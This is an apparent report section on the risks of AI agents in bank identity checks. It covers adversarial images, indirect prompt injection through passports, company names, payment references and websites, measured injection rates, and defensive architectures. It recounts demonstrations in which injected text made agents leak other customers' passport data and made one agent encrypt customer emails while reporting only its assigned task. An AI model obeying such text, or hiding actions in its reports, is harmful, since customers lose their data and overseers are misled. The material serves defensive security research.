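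Such images can exist because a model combines a huge number of small effects. Suppose a model computes a score by adding up the effects of a million pixel values, and an invisible change to any one of them moves the score by 0.00001. If the changes raise or lower the score at random, they largely cancel out and the total is typically about 0.01, but if they all move it in the same direction, the total is 10. Ordinary camera noise is close to the random case, so a model can be reliable on everyday photos and still be misled by adversarial images that are nearly identical to them. Real models do more than add, but their scores often respond to very small changes much as a simple sum would.

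Multimodal models inherit this weakness from their image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers that the language model can process. Developers often train an encoder separately on large collections of images. Jain and colleagues explain that when an image fools the encoder, the rest of the model receives a false description of the picture and has no other information about it.

In onboarding, *x* might be a genuine passport whose expiry date the model misreads, a forgery that the model would otherwise have flagged, or a selfie. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes impersonation, where the system matches the attacker to somebody else, from obfuscation, where it fails to match the attacker to their own face. Someone applying with a stolen passport needs to impersonate its owner. Obfuscation could help a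 known fraudster whose new selfie the bank compares with a gallery of old ones.

### An experiment on invoices

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial examples on models that answer questions about documents. It used 1,000 invoices, with five questions each, and two small open models, Pix2Struct and Donut, which read a page without separate OCR software. The attacks were meant to make a model give a stock reply chosen in advance, such as "Unclear", instead of the right answer.

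When the researchers targeted one question and could change the whole page slightly, they succeeded nearly every time with Pix2Struct and just under 80 percent of the time with Donut (for which they allowed a larger change). When they could make stronger changes but only to a small patch, they succeeded almost every time with Pix2Struct but less than 20 percent of the time with Donut. The answers to the other questions mostly did not change, so a few correct fields on a page are weak evidence that the model read the rest correctly.

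Controlling several answers at once was much harder. With Donut, the success rate was close to zero when the attack targeted even two questions. An identity check compares several fields with each other, so a fraudster who wants a false birth date accepted has to control how the model reads several fields and keep those readings consistent. But if a bank asks its model only whether a document is genuine, the fraudster needs to change just one answer.

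The two models, Pix2Struct and Donut, also differ greatly from a bank's agent. Each has fewer than 300 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and neither read even the unaltered invoices well. On those pages, Pix2Struct's answers were on average 51 percent similar to the correct ones, and Donut's were 41 percent similar. The researchers write that the method would extend to false payment amounts, but they tested only harmless replies.

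### What the attacker has to know

Pintore and colleagues assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, how it prepares an image, and the exact question it will receive. This gives an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, as the researchers say. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals and has to either learn from its answers or prepare the image on a different model and hope the effect transfers.

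Kilany and Mahfouz point out that white-box access is often unrealistic because companies rarely publish their models' parameters. That secrecy protects a bank less if its vendor built the product on an open model that anyone can download. The survey also describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker needs full access to prepare a tool but not to use it.

Black-box attacks are common in the research literature. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box access and 4 partial access, while 9 cover several levels. It doesn't follow that invisible changes to a passport photo usually work on an unknown model, because only 20 of the 65 works are mainly about making a model's output wrong. The others cover getting around safety rules, taking control of a model through instructions, or corrupting its training data, and some of those attacks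 need much less precision than δ does.

### From the laboratory to an onboarding system

Even an attacker who knows the model has to get the altered pixels to it intact. Upload software commonly resizes and compresses images, which changes many pixel values and may destroy part of δ. In the invoice experiment, however, the changes survived saving to a file and the resizing that each model applies, though the researchers had reconstructed that resizing in advance. An applicant would find it harder to reconstruct the processing in a bank's private software. Pintore and colleagues didn't test whether their changes survive compression by such software.

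Rephotographing wasn't tested either. A new photo adds blur, reflections and sensor noise, and it lines up the pixels differently, so it would probably disrupt a subtle change more than compression does. An applicant can choose the exact pixel values if a form accepts any image file, but would need video injection to do so if the bank's app photographs the document.

Repeating a reading helps only if something about it changes, because a model given the same pixels and the same question will probably make the same mistake again. In the invoice experiment, changes that the researchers optimised for one set of questions had little effect on answers to the others, even when the aim was just to cause errors. This suggests that an attacker would struggle with a question they hadn't anticipated, though the study doesn't show whether rewording a question is enough. The bank can also read the document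 with ordinary OCR, which gives it a second result from a different kind of program.

Some black-box attacks also rely on submitting many versions of an image and watching how the answer changes. A bank can make this much harder by limiting attempts and never showing applicants a score.

Compressing or shrinking every upload might remove an adversarial change, but it might also remove traces of ordinary forgery. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, compression and noise lowered the accuracy of forgery detectors towards chance. A bank could run the forgery check on the original image and give a recompressed copy to the agent that reads the fields.

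Developers can also include adversarial examples in a model's training. Kilany and Mahfouz describe this as the most popular defence for face verification. However, the training takes longer, and a model that resists the attacks it has trained on may still fail against others. Other defences try to detect or filter out the adversarial change before the image reaches the model. If a filter also alters honest applicants' photos, more of those photos may fail the face match, so some designs filter only the images that a detector has flagged.

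### Has it happened in a live KYC system?

There appears to be no public case of an adversarial example getting an applicant through a live KYC system. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* lists incidents from 2023 to 2026, all of which involve forged or AI-generated documents. The list includes 2024 alerts from FinCEN and the FBI about criminals using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents for bank fraud.

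One likely reason is that fraudsters don't need anything so elaborate. If a general model accepts a quarter or more of ordinary forged cards, sending several forgeries is easier than studying the model. This could change as forgery detection improves.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none have occurred. A reviewer who opens the image sees nothing unusual, and a bank that later discovers the fraud may attribute it to an ordinary model error. If the bank kept only a resized copy of the upload, resizing may have removed the change that caused the error.

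## Can text in a submitted document act as an instruction to the agent?

Yes, an agent examining a document may follow an instruction in it that the bank never gave. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in material the agent processes and not from the person using the agent. Unlike most invisible changes to pixels, it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters, because the attacker writes in ordinary language. An instruction can also change what the agent does next, whereas an altered pixel pattern may change only one answer.

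### One sequence for everything

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a bank's agent starts a case, the software around the model joins the bank's instructions, the applicant's form, and the text of the passport and company papers into one sequence, then adds the results of each search later. If a multimodal model examines the passport image directly, the output of its image encoder goes into the same sequence, so words printed in the picture can also reach the model.

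The model then computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The model predicts each new token from the whole sequence so far, which may start with a few hundred tokens from the bank and continue with a few thousand from the applicant. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The agent's actions are also generated this way. For example, a request to search a register is a series of tokens that the surrounding software recognises and executes. Text anywhere in the sequence can therefore make any action available to the agent more or less likely.

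Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins and ends, and they train models to give the operator's instructions priority over any instructions in a document. But a model learns to respect those markers from examples, so the training makes it less likely to follow a document's instructions without ruling it out.

The agent can't ignore all text in a document that calls for further action. A company extract may state that it is valid only with an annex, or that a later filing has replaced it. A good analyst would look for the annex, and a bank wants its agent to do the same. So the agent has to follow some of the guidance in documents and refuse the rest, and it will sometimes misjudge which guidance to follow.

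### Why databases could be fixed

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Many websites used to look up a customer by inserting the visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could change what the command did, and in bad cases could read or alter the whole database.

The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The database treats the name as a value to look up, so nothing in the name can become part of the command.

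Language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar remedy. Database engines handle commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that distinction, but a language model only predicts the next token. Current defences try to add the distinction from outside, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI conceded the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

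David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less access can trick into using its access for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

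Banks already rely on components that are sometimes wrong, such as face matchers, and measure their error rates. A low enough rate of successful injection would likewise be acceptable for many tasks. But an agent's mistake can affect everything the agent has access to, including other customers' files, while a face matcher's mistake affects only one application.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults eventually made the attacks rare, but only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears that the pattern will repeat as firms build language models into most of their software, this time without a complete remedy.

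### A passport that exposed other customers' records

The best-known demonstration in KYC comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. TrendAI researcher Sean Park presented it at a San Francisco conference in March 2026, according to Trend Micro's *TrendAI at unprompted 2026* (2026). The researchers built a test pipeline that copied the stages of a real one and kept the customer records in their own test database.

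TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a fairly ordinary design in which a customer uploads a passport image through a web page and OCR software converts it to text. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code receives this text but not the image. It extracts the name, date of birth, document number and other fields, saves them in a database, and displays them for the customer to confirm.

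The researchers uploaded a passport image that contained hostile text. The agent treated the text as an instruction, retrieved other customers' passport details, and copied them into the uploader's record. The confirmation page then displayed them to the uploader.

OCR is sometimes proposed as a safeguard because it transcribes text without acting on it. In *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Bulatov argues for keeping language models away from raw documents and using deterministic software to extract the data. Bulatov is chief technology officer of a company that sells OCR products, but the argument has merit where the fields are fixed. It does not extend to systems that pass OCR output to a language model. In TrendAI's pipeline, the OCR step worked properly, so the hostile text reached the model intact.

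Bulatov's article also describes the stolen data as going to an external address, whereas in TrendAI's own account it appeared on the pipeline's confirmation page. A bank could block every outgoing connection from its agent and still leak records through that page, which customers are supposed to see.

Conventional security tools would have had little to detect. The upload was an image with words in it, the agent used only tools the researchers had approved, and the account that sent requests to the database had permission to make them.

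#### What 2,600 runs showed

To test whether the weakness was specific to one model, the researchers tried 200 hostile texts on each of 13 models, a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked data, fully or partly, in response to at least one text.

This finding covers many models but does not show that any of them leaks often, since a model that leaked part of a record once in 200 runs (0.5 percent) would count. TrendAI presents the results as evidence of breadth, not as a ranking, and expects the numbers to change with each new release. Models released since then may resist many of the same texts. But a fraudster needs only one text that works, and because a model's output varies between runs, a text that fails or partly succeeds once may succeed on another attempt.

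TrendAI blames the design of the pipeline more than the models. It regards the root cause as the difference in access between the applicant and the agent. An applicant could upload a document and view only their own record, while the agent could read and write every record in the database, so anyone who could steer the agent gained its access. TrendAI adds that whether a real KYC system has the same weakness depends on what its agent may access and what checks stand between the document and the database.

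This diagnosis is compatible with David C's. Hostile text can redirect an agent because models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and the agent's access determines how much harm follows. But the gap in access explains only some of the possible harm. An onboarding agent's job is to judge the applicant's own file. Hostile text could cause it to report that a forged passport looks genuine, or to skip a search that would have revealed a shell company, without the agent accessing anyone else's data. TrendAI tested for leaks, not false acceptances, so its results don't show how often an agent would approve an applicant it should have refused.

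The same researchers attacked agents that handle customer support tickets, again in systems they had set up themselves. One agent disclosed login credentials. Another encrypted every email address in a customer table, making them unusable without the attacker's key, then finished its assigned task and reported only the task. The second attack worked on six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded. An analyst who reads only an agent's closing report may have no reason to suspect that it did anything else.

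### Company names

Hostile text can also come from outside the applicant's upload. Companies choose their own names, for example, and a company register passes them on.

A similar problem arose in Britain before banks used AI agents. On 16 October 2020, somebody registered a company whose name contained web code. If a website displays such a name carelessly, a visitor's browser may run the code instead of showing it. Eleven days later the company's name was changed to *THAT COMPANY WHOSE NAME USED TO CONTAIN HTML SCRIPT TAGS LTD*, which is still its name in the public register. Companies House now discloses the original name only on request. The company gave its business as IT consultancy and dissolved in 2023, so the name was probably closer to a joke than to an attack.

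The case still shows that an official source can pass on hostile text. The register accurately recorded the name the company had chosen, and any firm that copied register data into its own systems would have copied the code too. Downloading the entry directly from the register doesn't help, because the company may have written the hostile part itself.

The law has since changed. Companies House, the UK company registrar, can now reject a name if it has reason to believe the name contains computer code or is intended to facilitate fraud, according to its *Our new powers to challenge and change company names* (2024). If a company ignores an order to change its name, the registrar can choose a new one after 28 days, such as the company's number. These powers deal well with the 2020 case but fit prompt injection less well, because an instruction to a language model can be plain English with no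 code. The fraud ground might cover such an instruction if an official recognised the name's purpose. Companies also file accounts and resolutions, which have far more room for text than a name does.

### Payment references and web pages

Once an account is open, the agents that monitor it read payment descriptions, and anyone who can send money to the account can write one. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test from their security company Blue41's work to secure the in-app assistant of Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a transfer of €0.02 with hostile text in the description. When the recipient later asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions, it could deliver a convincing phishing message.

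The assistant answers customers' questions and has no part in KYC, so the test is only indirect evidence about onboarding or monitoring. But an agent that investigates unusual payments would read the same descriptions. The Bunq test also shows that the person who writes the hostile text need not be the customer. If a bank finds such text in an account's payment history, the bank should be cautious about holding it against the account holder, who may know nothing about it.

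An agent that screens for adverse media visits sites on the open web. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make visiting AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A company with something to hide could try to get a clean screening result by putting text aimed at a bank's screening agent on its own website, which the agent would have good reason to visit.

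*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for attacks of this kind. This could matter a great deal for KYC, because online document generators let people forge documents by filling in a form, and similar services could make prompt injection just as easy. No such service aimed at identity checks seems to have come to light.

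A bank keeps an applicant's documents for years and reviews the file periodically, so a later agent with different tools and perhaps more access may read hostile text that had no effect at onboarding. If the first agent copied part of that text into its summary, the later agent may mistake it for the bank's own work.

### People who write for automated reviewers

Most of these examples involve security researchers or professional criminals, but people with an ordinary interest in a decision have tried prompt injection too. A man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a court filing for any AI system reading it to side with him, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The judge called the attempt "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. It is believed to be the first documented attempt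 on a US court. There is no sign that an AI system influenced the ruling.

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 research papers for AI reviewers to judge the papers favourably. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV, which causes the recruiter's model to recommend the candidate.

A bank applicant is in a similar position to these people. They know or suspect that software will read the document, they want a particular result, and they write at least part of the text. Someone who would never buy a forged passport might still add a line to a business plan instructing the software, perhaps thinking it a harmless trick. Banks should therefore expect some attempts from applicants whose identity is genuine.

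An injected instruction isn't always easy to distinguish from ordinary dishonesty. A company document can contain a false claim that an auditor has already verified the owner. If an agent believes the claim and skips its own check, it has been misled without being given an instruction, just as plausible letters misled the human investigators at ABN AMRO. A detector that looks only for commands would miss the false claim.

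### How often injection works on current models

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. They cover two very different tests.

The first uses a fixed collection of attacks, which the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. In its 37 scenarios, an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The 1,804 attacks came from public competitions and worked on several models. They are meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or moving money.

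Fable 5.1 followed the injected instruction in 0.1 percent of single attempts. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it 1.0 percent of the time. The rate was 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5, 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the best model from another developer), and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the rest. For Fable 5.1, the risk grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so limiting resubmissions helps here too.

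Results also varied by task. With 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0 percent when the agent used tools and 4.1 percent when it operated a computer through the screen. An onboarding agent that calls a register through a programming interface resembles the first case, while one that clicks through a bank's older software resembles the second.

The other test uses an automated attacker that adapts. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports results with and without its injection probes, which inspect incoming material and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows results with extended reasoning on.

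| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but clearly worse against the adaptive attacker. A bank that chose between them based only on the fixed attacks might pick the weaker one for its purposes. Sonnet 5 resisted the adaptive attacker best, although it was not the most capable model.

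Attacks on Fable 5.1 with probes breached 18 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. If every attempt had had the same 2.05 percent chance of success, they would have breached about 39. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any one deployment.

Anthropic describes the adaptive test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try 200 times. A real fraudster doesn't usually know how a bank has set up its agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. The fixed test favours the model, because its attacks weren't designed for the model being tested. The risk from a determined applicant probably lies between the two results, though neither test includes an identity check. An onboarding fraudster may also want something much less conspicuous than a data leak, such as a slightly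 lower risk rating, and a model trained to refuse blatant requests may be less likely to detect an attempt to get one.

#### Comparing figures between tests

Even results reported under the same benchmark name are hard to compare. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the September document reports 4.8 percent for the same model. Anthropic's newer figures include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which is probably the main reason for the increase.

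The Decoder also reported that none of the attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. This result is relevant to adverse media screening, where agents search the web. But according to the September document, the attacks in Anthropic's browser test came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and still succeed against newer models that run without extra safeguards. A bank that builds its own agent on the same model may not have those safeguards. VentureBeat (2026) found a similar contrast for Opus 4.8, whose figures differed by an order of magnitude between settings, and noted that other developers don't publish such a breakdown.

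In the fixed test, Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology filters sent 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to the older Opus 4.8, mostly in coding tasks. The success rate was about the same whichever model answered, so this doesn't seem to have made Fable 5.1's result look better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The trend is encouraging for banks that keep their models up to date, but a bank that still uses a model it approved a year ago doesn't benefit.

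### No public case in a live KYC system

No bank or KYC provider appears to have publicly reported a prompt injection that succeeded in its live identity checks. *The New KYC Threat Model*, published by the identity verification vendor Incode, treats TrendAI's work as a research demonstration rather than a breach of a live system. The Bunq test comes closest to a real case because it involved a real bank's product, but Blue41 ran it in cooperation with the bank.

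Few onboarding agents have been in use for long, which may be the main reason. Forgery is also still easier than prompt injection for someone who only wants an account. Prompt injection is more useful to someone who wants other customers' data, and the bank would be less likely to mistake that kind of attack for a routine error.

Secrecy could hide some cases. Banks are not allowed to disclose their reports of suspicious activity, and a firm that notifies a data protection regulator of a breach doesn't always have to tell the public. But hostile text is easier to find afterwards than an invisible change to an image, because it has to survive as text to work. A bank with full records can search its old files once it knows what to look for.

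## Which system designs limit what a hostile document can do?

No current model reliably ignores instructions in a document, so a bank has to assume that some hostile documents will mislead its agent. The most dependable limits on the damage are in the ordinary software around the model, because nothing written in a document can change them. They work well against data leaks and unauthorised actions, but less well against a false answer about the applicant's own file, which is what most fraudsters want.

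### Trusted capture

If a bank's upload form accepts any image file, the applicant can edit the image before sending it. With trusted capture, the bank's app takes the photo and sends it straight to the bank. Apple and Google offer services that let the bank's server check that a request comes from the unmodified app on a genuine phone.

Trusted capture makes video injection and invisible pixel changes harder. But an applicant can still photograph a forged card or a screen, and someone who has taken control of the phone may be able to feed the app false images. Trusted capture does little against prompt injection, because printed words remain readable in a photograph. It also rarely covers company papers, because they usually arrive as files.

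### A few fields instead of a page

The next defence is to reduce the document to a few values before any model with tools sees it. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split an agent into two models. One reads the untrusted material but has no control over the agent's actions. It can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. The other model chooses the actions and sees only those values, none of which can hold an instruction. The design also caps the length of any list of values, since a long series of numbers could encode text.

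Most passport fields fit this scheme. The nationality comes from a list of country codes, the birth date is three small numbers, and software can check the document number against the issuing country's format.

A passport's machine-readable zone has room for 39 characters of name, which is enough for a short hostile instruction. A bank can guard against this by storing the name as an opaque variable, which the model can refer to but not read. The model requests a sanctions search on "the applicant's name", and ordinary software fills in the name. If the search produces a possible match, a separate model without tools can compare the details and return "same person", "different person" or "unclear".

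Fixed types don't ensure that the values are true. A document can mislead the reading model into returning a birth date that is valid as a date but false. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection. That is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but it leaves out the main risk in an identity check.

### Cross-checks in ordinary code

Fixed rules can catch some false values. Software compares the printed birth date with the machine-readable one and with the application form, recalculates the check digits, and looks for the same document number in earlier applications. A hostile document that changes the model's reading of one field will usually produce a mismatch. In the invoice experiment, it was close to impossible for an attacker to control even two answers at once with one of the two models.

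Software rules that compare values, such as two birth dates, need those values from separate sources. If the agent supplies both dates, the software is comparing two outputs of the same misled model, so an ordinary OCR program should supply one of them. A mismatch should also stop the case automatically, because hostile text can influence the agent's decision if the agent may decide whether the mismatch matters.

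A careful forger passes all of these checks by making the document consistent, and online generators that fill in forged documents can do this for their customers.

### Asking the issuer

Only the issuer knows for certain whether it issued a document, and some governments let businesses check with the issuer. Australia's Document Verification Service compares a document's details with the issuing agency's records, and many US states answer similar queries about driving licences. The US Social Security Administration tells financial institutions whether a name, birth date and Social Security number match its records, provided the customer consents.

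Checking a document's details with its issuer exposes invented people and altered details, however good the image is. A reply of only "match" or "no match" also can't carry hostile text to the agent, whereas a company register entry can, because it contains text that the company wrote.

A match with the issuer's records doesn't show that the applicant is the person named. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO used real people's identity documents, and an issuer would probably have confirmed their details. Many countries also don't offer foreign banks a way to check details with the issuer.

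### Signed digital credentials

A digital credential brings the issuer's confirmation with it, much as a passport chip does. In a mobile driving licence, the issuer combines each field with a random number and computes a short fingerprint, called a hash:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, field nameᵢ, valueᵢ)

The issuer signs the list of hashes together with a public key that belongs to the holder's phone. If the customer agrees to share only a name and birth date, the phone sends those two values, their random numbers and the signed list. The bank recomputes the two hashes, finds them in the list and checks the issuer's signature. The random numbers stop the bank from guessing the hidden fields by trying every possible value. The phone also signs data from the current session with its own secret key, so a copy of the credential is useless on another phone.

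The bank receives a few labelled values instead of a page, so no language model has to read a document. This eliminates the problems of altered images, misread digits and text hidden in a page background. The remaining risks are fraud at the issuing office, customers who lend or sell access to their phones, and hostile text in the few fields that allow free text.

Availability of digital IDs is still limited in December 2026. Around twenty US states had begun issuing mobile driving licences by the end of 2025, but US banks don't have to accept them. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by late December 2026, but Germany had planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. From late December 2027, EU banks must accept a wallet when a customer asks to use one. The EU's new anti-money-laundering rules, which apply from July 2027, allow this kind of identification,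 so for about five months banks will be able to accept wallets but won't have to.

A digital identity wallet protects a bank from fraud only when applicants use it. If the bank also accepts uploaded photos of identity documents, a forger will upload a photo instead. The bank could set lower initial limits on accounts opened with a photo.

### 50,000 records or one

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. If an onboarding agent can read a bank's 50,000 customer records, a hostile document that misleads it exposes all of them. Suppose instead that the agent can return only six fields for the current application: name, birth date, nationality, document number, issuing country and expiry date. The surrounding software sets the application number, and the agent can't change it. A hostile document then exposes only the record of the person who uploaded it.

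Least privilege greatly reduces leaks, although the model is just as easy to mislead as before. If one hostile document in a hundred succeeds, restricting the agent's access from 50,000 records to one reduces the average exposure per document from 500 records to 0.01. This restriction does not lower the false acceptance rate, because the agent may still return a false name. The bank then screens the wrong person against the sanctions lists, finds nothing and opens the account.

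The same reasoning applies to the agent's other tools. An agent that searches the news needs a name and perhaps a birth year, but not the passport image. The agent can propose values for the record while ordinary software writes them. Each application should start in a fresh session so that no earlier file remains in the agent's working memory.

A bank can test these limits without writing any hostile text. It can log in with the agent's permissions, request another customer's record and check that the database denies access.

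The bank can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defensive set-ups, learning from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. In the TrendAI demonstration, where stolen passport details appeared on the uploader's confirmation page, such a filter could have compared the page with the current application, though it can only block data it can identify as someone else's.

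### A decision step that never reads the page

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They apply this principle to ten kinds of agent. The closest to onboarding is an assistant that ranks job candidates, because the people being assessed write the documents it reads.

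If one model reads all the CVs together, a candidate can insert text that promotes their own application or discredits the others. In a safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form with entries such as years of experience, and another step ranks the forms. A dishonest candidate can still inflate their own form but can't affect anyone else's. The researchers accept this remaining risk because a candidate could achieve the same by sending an impressive CV. A bank can't accept it so easily, because its checks are meant to catch applicants who lie about themselves.

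In onboarding, the decision step would receive the extracted fields, the cross-check results, the issuer's answer and the screening result, but no text from the document. An experiment in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) suggests that a written summary by the reading agent is a poor substitute for these separate inputs. Cheng and Tsao split an email assistant into a reader that couldn't send messages and a sender that saw only the reader's structured summary. They then replayed 649 attacks that had worked on an undivided assistant.

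With the split and the structured summary together, none of the 649 attacks caused an unauthorised email. The split alone let 2 through, while the summary alone let 92 through, so most of the protection came from taking the sending tool away from the reader. Injected content still reached 63.7 percent of the summaries. It triggered no emails, but a persuasive sentence in the input can mislead a model that judges applicants, even if that model has no tools. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary.

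### Should a language model read the document at all?

Bulatov, the OCR vendor's technology chief, wants language models kept away from raw documents. In his view, reading an identity document is a verification task that should involve no probabilistic interpretation and needs software whose results an auditor can reproduce. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be made reliably safe, but they let a model read hostile text if it has no tools and other software restricts its output.

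Both positions keep tools away from anything that has read the document, but they disagree about whether a model without tools may read it.

For passports and identity cards, Bulatov has the better argument. The layout is known, the machine-readable zone repeats the important fields, and a language model adds little to their extraction while introducing another source of error. But OCR also misreads characters, and forgery classifiers are as probabilistic as language models, so excluding language models doesn't make the whole check deterministic.

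Company documents support the case for using a model, because OCR can transcribe a shareholders' agreement but can't work out that a clause on page 30 gives a minority owner control. If a model doesn't interpret the text, a bank employee must. A model without tools that returns owners' names as opaque values and their shares as percentages seems a defensible compromise, provided the bank then checks each owner independently. Bulatov has a commercial interest in the stricter answer, and several of the researchers on the other side work for companies that build or secure AI agents.

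### What separation costs

Jacob and colleagues tested fixed-type fields on three tasks. A shopping agent received each product review as two scores, a calendar agent received an email exchange as a list of time slots, and a programming agent received a bug report as a category, file and line numbers. The attacks stopped working in all three tasks. Only the programming agent became less useful, probably because the explanations in a bug report are hard to reduce to fixed choices. Fixed-type fields would therefore probably suit a passport check, which resembles the calendar task, better than working out who owns a company, which is more like fixing a bug.

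CaMeL is a stricter and widely studied design. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request before seeing any outside data. A separate model without tools processes the data, and the surrounding software tracks where each value came from. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on 60 tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance. In each task, the agent must also follow a helpful third-party instruction, such as a request to log in before paying.

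The table shows the results by Jacob and colleagues, followed by some of those that Li and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o.

| Defence and task | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the defence | Tasks completed, without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-type fields, shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Fixed-type fields, calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixed-type fields, bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
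| Detector that filters out suspected instructions, open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 0.9% | 53.3% → 0% |
| CaMeL, open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
| Initial plan that the agent can revise, open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 0.8% | 53.3% → 30.0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks. An agent can block every attack by doing nothing, so a bank needs to see the completion rate alongside the attack success rate. Li and colleagues mainly used older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack the researchers chose.

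CaMeL does much better where an agent can plan ahead. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran it with five models on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Verifying an individual takes nearly the same steps each time, so the drop there is probably towards the lower end. But tracing a company's owners may require following a filing to another country's register, a step the agent could not have planned in advance.

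Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that even when an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the agent takes. For example, an onboarding plan already contains the branch "open the account", and a false field value may be enough to trigger it.

#### Agents that pass text to each other

Many banks plan to use several agents together, and protecting each one separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three ran CaMeL. The first two safely handled hostile text in the database as data. But the coordinator included that text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

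The remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps anything derived from a document out of the instruction channel. In a broader test with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9 percent without protection, 0.2 percent with each agent protected individually, and zero with separate channels. On the professional tasks, the extra channel reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so these attacks were too weak to test the newest models properly.

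### Actions that need evidence

Most of these designs keep hostile instructions away from the agent's tools. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, May 2026) addresses a problem closer to forgery, in which an agent acts on false information, whether or not anyone gave it an instruction.

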